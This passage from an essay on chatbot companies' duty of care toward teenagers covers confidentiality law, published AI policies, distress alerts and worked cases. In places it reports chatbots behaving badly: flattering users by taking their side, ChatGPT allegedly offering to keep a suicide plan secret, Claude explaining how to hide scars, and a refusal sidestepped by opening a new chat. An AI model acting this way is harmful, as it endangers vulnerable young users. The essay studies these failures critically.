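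The evidence for reliance is mixed. Gallagher (2025), in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association that young people are likely to place heightened trust in AI characters, particularly those that pose as friends or mentors, though this is expert judgement rather than a measurement. MacPhee and Sgaier report that many young people who used AI for their mental health knew it was telling them what they wanted to hear. One compared its effect to a band-aid on a giant gash. But the premise requires only that replies influence what teenagers do, and people can act on a reply without trusting its source much. The adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did so when they knew that an AI had taken their side.

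Companies' statements support the third premise. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), "We know some teens turn to ChatGPT during hard moments." Anthropic says it bars under-18s from Claude because younger users are more at risk of adverse effects from talking to chatbots. Both statements date from late 2025, so a court would need other evidence of what the companies foresaw before then. They also don't show that a company could foresee a gradual loss of human support, which no study has yet demonstrated in teenagers. The argument is therefore much stronger for acute danger than for this gradual loss.

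Newer models do better on crisis tests, which suggests that companies can reduce some of the harm. How much a teenager can reasonably be expected to give up for this depends on the measure. Companies can train a chatbot not to encourage secrecy without any loss to her, but alerting her parents may take away the only place where she felt able to talk.

Together, the premises make a good case that any service that admits minors, or does little to keep them out, owes them a duty of reasonable care. Courts have not yet decided whether to accept this argument.

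### The company's duties and the model's rules

A company's aims for teenagers don't always make good instructions for its model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it explains its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it gives its models. A company may well want teenagers to have people they can confide in, but a model that pursued this aim directly might nag, exaggerate the danger or withhold comfort until a teenager promised to call someone. A narrower rule would be safer, such as telling the model to answer the teenager's question, ask whether anyone else knows and suggest someone suitable to talk to.

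The company has other duties that a well-worded reply can't meet. Only the company can test a model before release, employ people to review alarming conversations, protect the records and publish how often its safeguards fail. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but answered in detail when they opened a new chat and asked again. The second reply might have been harmless to a different user, but the service had failed to carry the warning signs over from the earlier chat.

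This conflicts with some of the advice on attachment. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) recommends limiting a chatbot's memory to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship. A company could satisfy both by storing a warning that a user recently mentioned suicide, but not the details of her quarrel. Adam's Law allows for this because its default against memory has an exception for a child's safety.

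### Confidentiality between people

Therapists, teachers and doctors keep much of what teenagers tell them private, and the law sets the exceptions. The best-known exception comes from the 1969 killing of Tatiana Tarasoff by Prosenjit Poddar, who had told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill her. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which could mean warning them or calling the police, depending on the case. Some other states also require therapists to act in such cases, while some only permit it.

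The ruling concerned danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a patient who had died by suicide argued that the psychiatrist should have warned them, but a California appeal court declined to extend the ruling to their case. Therapists must still treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, and they may break confidentiality to prevent a death.

OpenAI has a procedure that resembles the *Tarasoff* duty. When users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. But banning someone doesn't protect the intended victim, and a company would struggle to do what a therapist could. The therapist knows the patient's name, has usually listened to him for hours and can ring him the next morning. The company may have only an email address and a threat against "Jake", and may not know whether Jake is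 a classmate or a character in a story.

Abuse is the second exception. Every American state requires certain professionals, including teachers, doctors and therapists, to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. They must report it if they have grounds for suspicion, even without proof or the child's permission. The APA mentions this duty as one difference between licensed professionals and chatbots.

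Online companies have one comparable duty under federal law, which is to report apparent child sexual abuse images they become aware of, though they don't have to search for them. An image is evidence in itself, but when a girl makes a remark about her stepfather, someone needs to talk to her to find out what she means. A teacher who makes a report can identify the girl, describe a bruise and check on her in class the next day, but a chatbot company may not know her surname or which town she lives in.

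The third comparison concerns parents. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a mother's challenge to guidance that allowed doctors to give under-16s contraceptive advice without parental consent. The court held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands well enough what it involves. Lord Fraser, one of the judges, added conditions, including that the doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents and should go ahead without them only if she refuses and her best interests require it. American rules vary by state. California lets minors aged 12 or over consent to outpatient counselling if they are mature enough.

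A doctor can judge a patient's maturity by talking to her face to face about one treatment, but a chatbot may not be able to distinguish a 14-year-old from a 40-year-old. However, a chatbot gives information rather than treatment, and a girl doesn't need permission to read about contraception in a library. Lord Fraser's advice on persuasion applies better to chatbots than the test of maturity does. A chatbot can encourage a girl to tell her parents and still help her if she doesn't.

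Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before a patient confides anything. A chatbot company could likewise tell teenagers, in two or three plain sentences, who may see their messages and what might lead to an alert. A chatbot should never promise to keep a secret, because the company stores the conversation and its reviewers may read it.

### Published rules and advice

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to promote offline relationships and trusted resources, to treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and to be transparent. ChatGPT is also supposed to take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI added that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors,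 encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Teenagers can still turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky think this may conflict with the new limits, since a warm voice can affect a teenager whatever the chatbot says about itself. Putting safety first also doesn't settle the hardest cases. For example, telling a violent father that his son is suicidal could help protect the boy from suicide but expose him to his father's violence.

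Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. Users must affirm that they are 18 or over, and if someone gives a younger age in conversation, the company reviews the account and disables it if it confirms that the user is a minor. Under Anthropic's published constitution of January 2026, a set of principles for training Claude, Claude should still adapt to signs that it is talking to a minor, but not assume so on thin evidence. Claude may also offer emotional support, provided that it shows concern for the user having other sources of support.

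Common Sense Media found that Claude often adapted. When testers avoided its questions about their age, it assumed they were teenagers and answered more cautiously. But it did not end the conversation even with substantial evidence that the user was a teenager, and Common Sense Media argued that the most responsible thing would have been to refuse to engage or shut down the chat. Doing either would be dangerous if a girl had just written that she wanted to die. Anthropic could help her first and close the account later. An age limit also gives teenagers a reason to hide their age, and those who hide it well get replies meant for adults.

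The APA advises people not to use chatbots as a substitute for professional care. It wants developers to disclose clearly and repeatedly that the user is talking to an AI, involve psychologists in designing safeguards, and make sure chatbots don't persuade users to avoid real-life conversations. It also recognises that a chatbot may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet for some young people, particularly those in unsafe homes.

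The advisory overstates a finding from Robb and Mann's survey. It gives 33% as the share of teenagers who would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person, but that was the share of companion users who had ever chosen a companion over a person for such a discussion, whether or not they generally preferred it. The overlap between the APA's advice and OpenAI's rules is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the APA reviewed an early draft of those rules and, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), the two are now developing guidance for families and clinicians together.

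### How distress alerts work

A distress alert is a message from a service to a parent or other contact when a user appears to be in danger. ChatGPT sends them only if a parent and a teenager have both agreed to link their accounts (Fortune, 2026). Software first looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and if they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification.

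OpenAI has since added alerts about possible eating disorders and violence. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar feature for adults. The table compares this feature with the rules for teenagers in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as they stood in late November 2026.

| | Teenager with a linked parent | Adult with a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
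| Who gets the alert | The linked parent or guardian | An adult the user has chosen |
| What can lead to one | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or action against the account over violence | Serious concern about self-harm |
| Human review beforehand | Yes for self-harm and eating; the process for violence may differ | Yes, with the aim of finishing within an hour |
| Warning to the user | None mentioned | ChatGPT says that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation |
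| What the alert contains | The type of concern, but no messages from the chat | The general reason, but no messages from the chat |
| How to stop alerts | Either side can unlink, and the parent learns of it if the teenager does | The user can remove the contact at any time |

Adults get more say than teenagers in who learns about their distress. Some difference is reasonable, because a teenager may need a parent's help even if she doesn't want it. But warning her before telling a parent would rarely do harm, and it would give her the chance to do it herself.

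OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and argues that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the reviewers. As an invented example, suppose 150 of 100,000 teenagers are in serious danger in a given week. If the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers receive 135 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If they recognise every real case and dismiss nine in ten of the false ones, parents get 135 justified alerts and about 100 mistaken ones, while 15 teenagers in danger go unnoticed. Torney and Radesky point out that OpenAI has not said how often its system misses cases, how long alerts take to arrive or how many families have linked accounts.

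Alerts probably go to the wrong families more often than they would by chance. A girl who gets on well with her mother is more likely to agree to link accounts than a boy who is afraid of his father, though the boy may need an adult's help more. If his father insists on linking their accounts, the boy can't unlink them without his father finding out.

### Five cases

If a sixteen-year-old boy tells a chatbot that his girlfriend has left him, it should sympathise, let him tell the story and help him with what he wants to know, such as whether to write to her. It has heard only his side, so it shouldn't call her selfish or assure him that he did nothing wrong. It could ask whether any of his friends know, and suggest he talk to one of them, a sibling or a parent. If he comes back with the same story every night, it might point this out and suggest he do something with a friend instead. Heartbreak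 is no reason to alert anyone, but if he writes that he can't see the point of going on, the chatbot should ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide.

If a thirteen-year-old girl asks whether it is normal that one of her breasts is larger than the other, a chatbot should tell her plainly that this is common and briefly explain when to see a doctor. It could mention her mother, a school nurse or a doctor as people to ask if she is worried, but it shouldn't lecture her about asking her mother or alert anyone. The same goes for a question about contraception. The chatbot can follow Lord Fraser by encouraging her to talk to a parent and still answering if she won't.

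Some questions about the body do point to danger. When one of Common Sense Media's testers asked how to hide scars, Claude described several techniques before asking whether the scars came from self-harm, when it should have asked first. A girl who wants to know how little she can eat also needs a different reply from one who asks about puberty, and an alert may be justified if her answers suggest an eating disorder.

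The third case is a fifteen-year-old boy who writes that he is gay and that his father has threatened to throw out any gay son of his. A chatbot that always recommends talking to a parent could do him serious harm. The chatbot should tell him that nothing is wrong with him, ask whether he is safe at home and make clear that he doesn't have to come out to anyone before he is ready. It can help him think about who has proved trustworthy, perhaps an aunt, a friend or a teacher. If he considers talking to a school counsellor, he should first ask what the counsellor would tell his parents. In the United States, he could also contact the Trevor Project, which runs a crisis service for LGBTQ+ young people.

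If a boy tells a chatbot that he is gay, it should not alert his parents, because being gay isn't dangerous and telling them could put him at risk. If he is also suicidal, an alert from OpenAI wouldn't include any of his messages, but a father who learns that his son may harm himself will want to know why and may search his phone. It would be better to let the boy name another adult in advance, as adult users can with a trusted contact, and to turn to a crisis service if he has named nobody.

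In the fourth case, a fourteen-year-old girl writes that her father beats her. The chatbot should take her seriously, tell her that it is not her fault and ask whether she is in danger now. If she is, it should tell her to ring the emergency services. It shouldn't question her in detail or suggest what may have happened, because leading questions can affect her memory and weaken a later investigation. It should suggest that she talk to an adult outside her father's control, such as a teacher, doctor or relative, or ring a child abuse hotline. It should also tell her that a teacher or doctor will probably have to report what she says. This may frighten her, but she would feel betrayed if she found out afterwards.

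An alert to her father could get her beaten again, and her mother may be afraid of him or take his side. OpenAI's published triggers don't include abuse, which at least avoids an automatic message to the abuser. The hardest question in the five cases is whether the company should report the abuse to the authorities against her wishes. A teacher would have to report it, and many children can't bring themselves to ask for help. But a report from a company that doesn't know her name or address may only lead to a visit that angers her father. The best rule for now is probably to help her reach a trained person immediately, and to report without her agreement only if a human reviewer finds a grave and immediate danger and the company can tell the authorities where she is.

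Finally, a seventeen-year-old girl writes that she is going to kill herself tonight. The reply should be short. It should ask whether she has already hurt herself, urge her to call emergency services or a crisis line, ask who is nearby and could sit with her, and ask her to move away from anything she could use to harm herself. The chatbot can offer to help her work out what to say when she wakes her mother, and it shouldn't end the conversation just because the subject is dangerous. It must not agree to keep the plan between the two of them, as ChatGPT allegedly offered to do with Adam Raine.

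Here the company should alert someone even if she objects, because she may otherwise die. It should normally alert a parent, or the emergency services if the parent is a danger to her or doesn't answer. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the emergency services about an imminent threat to life if it couldn't reach a parent. A passing wish not to exist doesn't justify alerting someone against her wishes. When Anthropic learns from outside its automated systems that a user may be at risk, it assesses how specific and imminent the danger of suicide is, and those are sensible criteria for alerts too.

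### The case against a duty of care

A critic could agree with most of these answers and still not want the law to require them. Teenagers confide in chatbots partly because nobody they know will find out. A company with a legal duty to protect them would read more of their messages, send more alerts and end more conversations, because it is more likely to be sued for missing a danger than for sending a needless alert. Teenagers would notice and say less, or move to services that ignore the duty. Teenagers with the worst parents would lose the most. The critic would prefer companies to be honest about what a chatbot is, refuse to help anyone harm themselves and otherwise keep the conversation private.

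Teenagers could well confide less once they know about alerts, though no published study appears to have tested this. But unlike a diary, a chatbot gives advice, and the company behind it has some responsibility for that advice. A duty of reasonable care would also apply to needless alerts. Revealing to a violent father that his son is gay would be as careless as ignoring a suicide plan. The objection is a good reason to keep the duty narrow, limit alerts to serious and immediate danger, and not punish a company for every sign it misses.

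A formal duty might also make chatbots look like qualified carers and so lead teenagers to rely on them more. Companies could counter this by stating plainly what their chatbots can't do, though it isn't known how many teenagers would take notice.

### Encouraging human contact without refusing to talk

If a girl writes that her best friend has stopped speaking to her, a chatbot could reply that it can't help with personal problems and that she should talk to a trusted adult. This reply mentions human support, but its main effect is to turn her away. If she came because she had nobody else to talk to, she now can't confide in the chatbot either.

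To encourage contact, the chatbot would first help with the quarrel. It might then ask whether her mother knows why she has been so quiet, offer to help her work out a first sentence, and suggest a good moment. If she says that her mother would only shout, it should accept this and ask about somebody else. It should let her come back if the talk goes badly. If it repeated the suggestion in every reply, she would soon ignore it.

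When a tester for Common Sense Media called Claude a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one and asked whether there were people in the tester's life who could. In the same tests, when another tester said they could no longer enjoy anything, Claude acknowledged the feeling, asked about self-harm, then asked whether the tester had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor.

About a third of the young people in Surgo Health's survey who had used AI for their mental health said it had not prompted them to seek professional care, MacPhee and Sgaier report. Some of them may not have needed professional care, and the survey didn't establish whether the chatbot had suggested talking to a friend or parent instead. A suggestion to see a professional can be useful, partly because many psychologists are used to discussing AI with patients. In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists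 say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, more than three-quarters of over 1,200 American psychologists reported that patients discuss AI in therapy.

### How to test this behaviour

Existing tests cover only part of this. Two of Anthropic's tests concern suicide and self-harm. One uses longer simulated conversations to check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, and whether it refuses too much or reveals too much. The other has Claude continue real conversations from partway through, and Anthropic's post now gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 91% on it, revised from 70%. OpenAI has begun to publish tests for under-18s on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. Its list of subjects does not include whether ChatGPT helps a teenager find somebody to talk to.

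A better test could use pairs of scripts that differ in one detail, much as Kim and colleagues compared two conversations about the same problem. In one script, a boy's father is kind but busy, and in the other he is violent. A good chatbot would suggest talking to the father in the first and to somebody else in the second. Raters who don't know which chatbot they are reading could judge whether it answered the boy's question, suggested a suitable person, and dropped the suggestion when he declined. They could also check whether it promised secrecy. The scripts should run over many messages and continue in a new chat, because safeguards have failed under those conditions.

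Scripts show what a chatbot writes but not whether it helps. To test that, researchers could randomly assign teenagers with everyday problems to a chatbot that encourages human contact or an otherwise identical one that doesn't, then ask a week later whom they had told and how it went. If 30% told somebody in one group and 40% in the other, the trial would need about 350 teenagers per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to count the talks that went badly, or persuading a boy to come out to a hostile father would count as a success.
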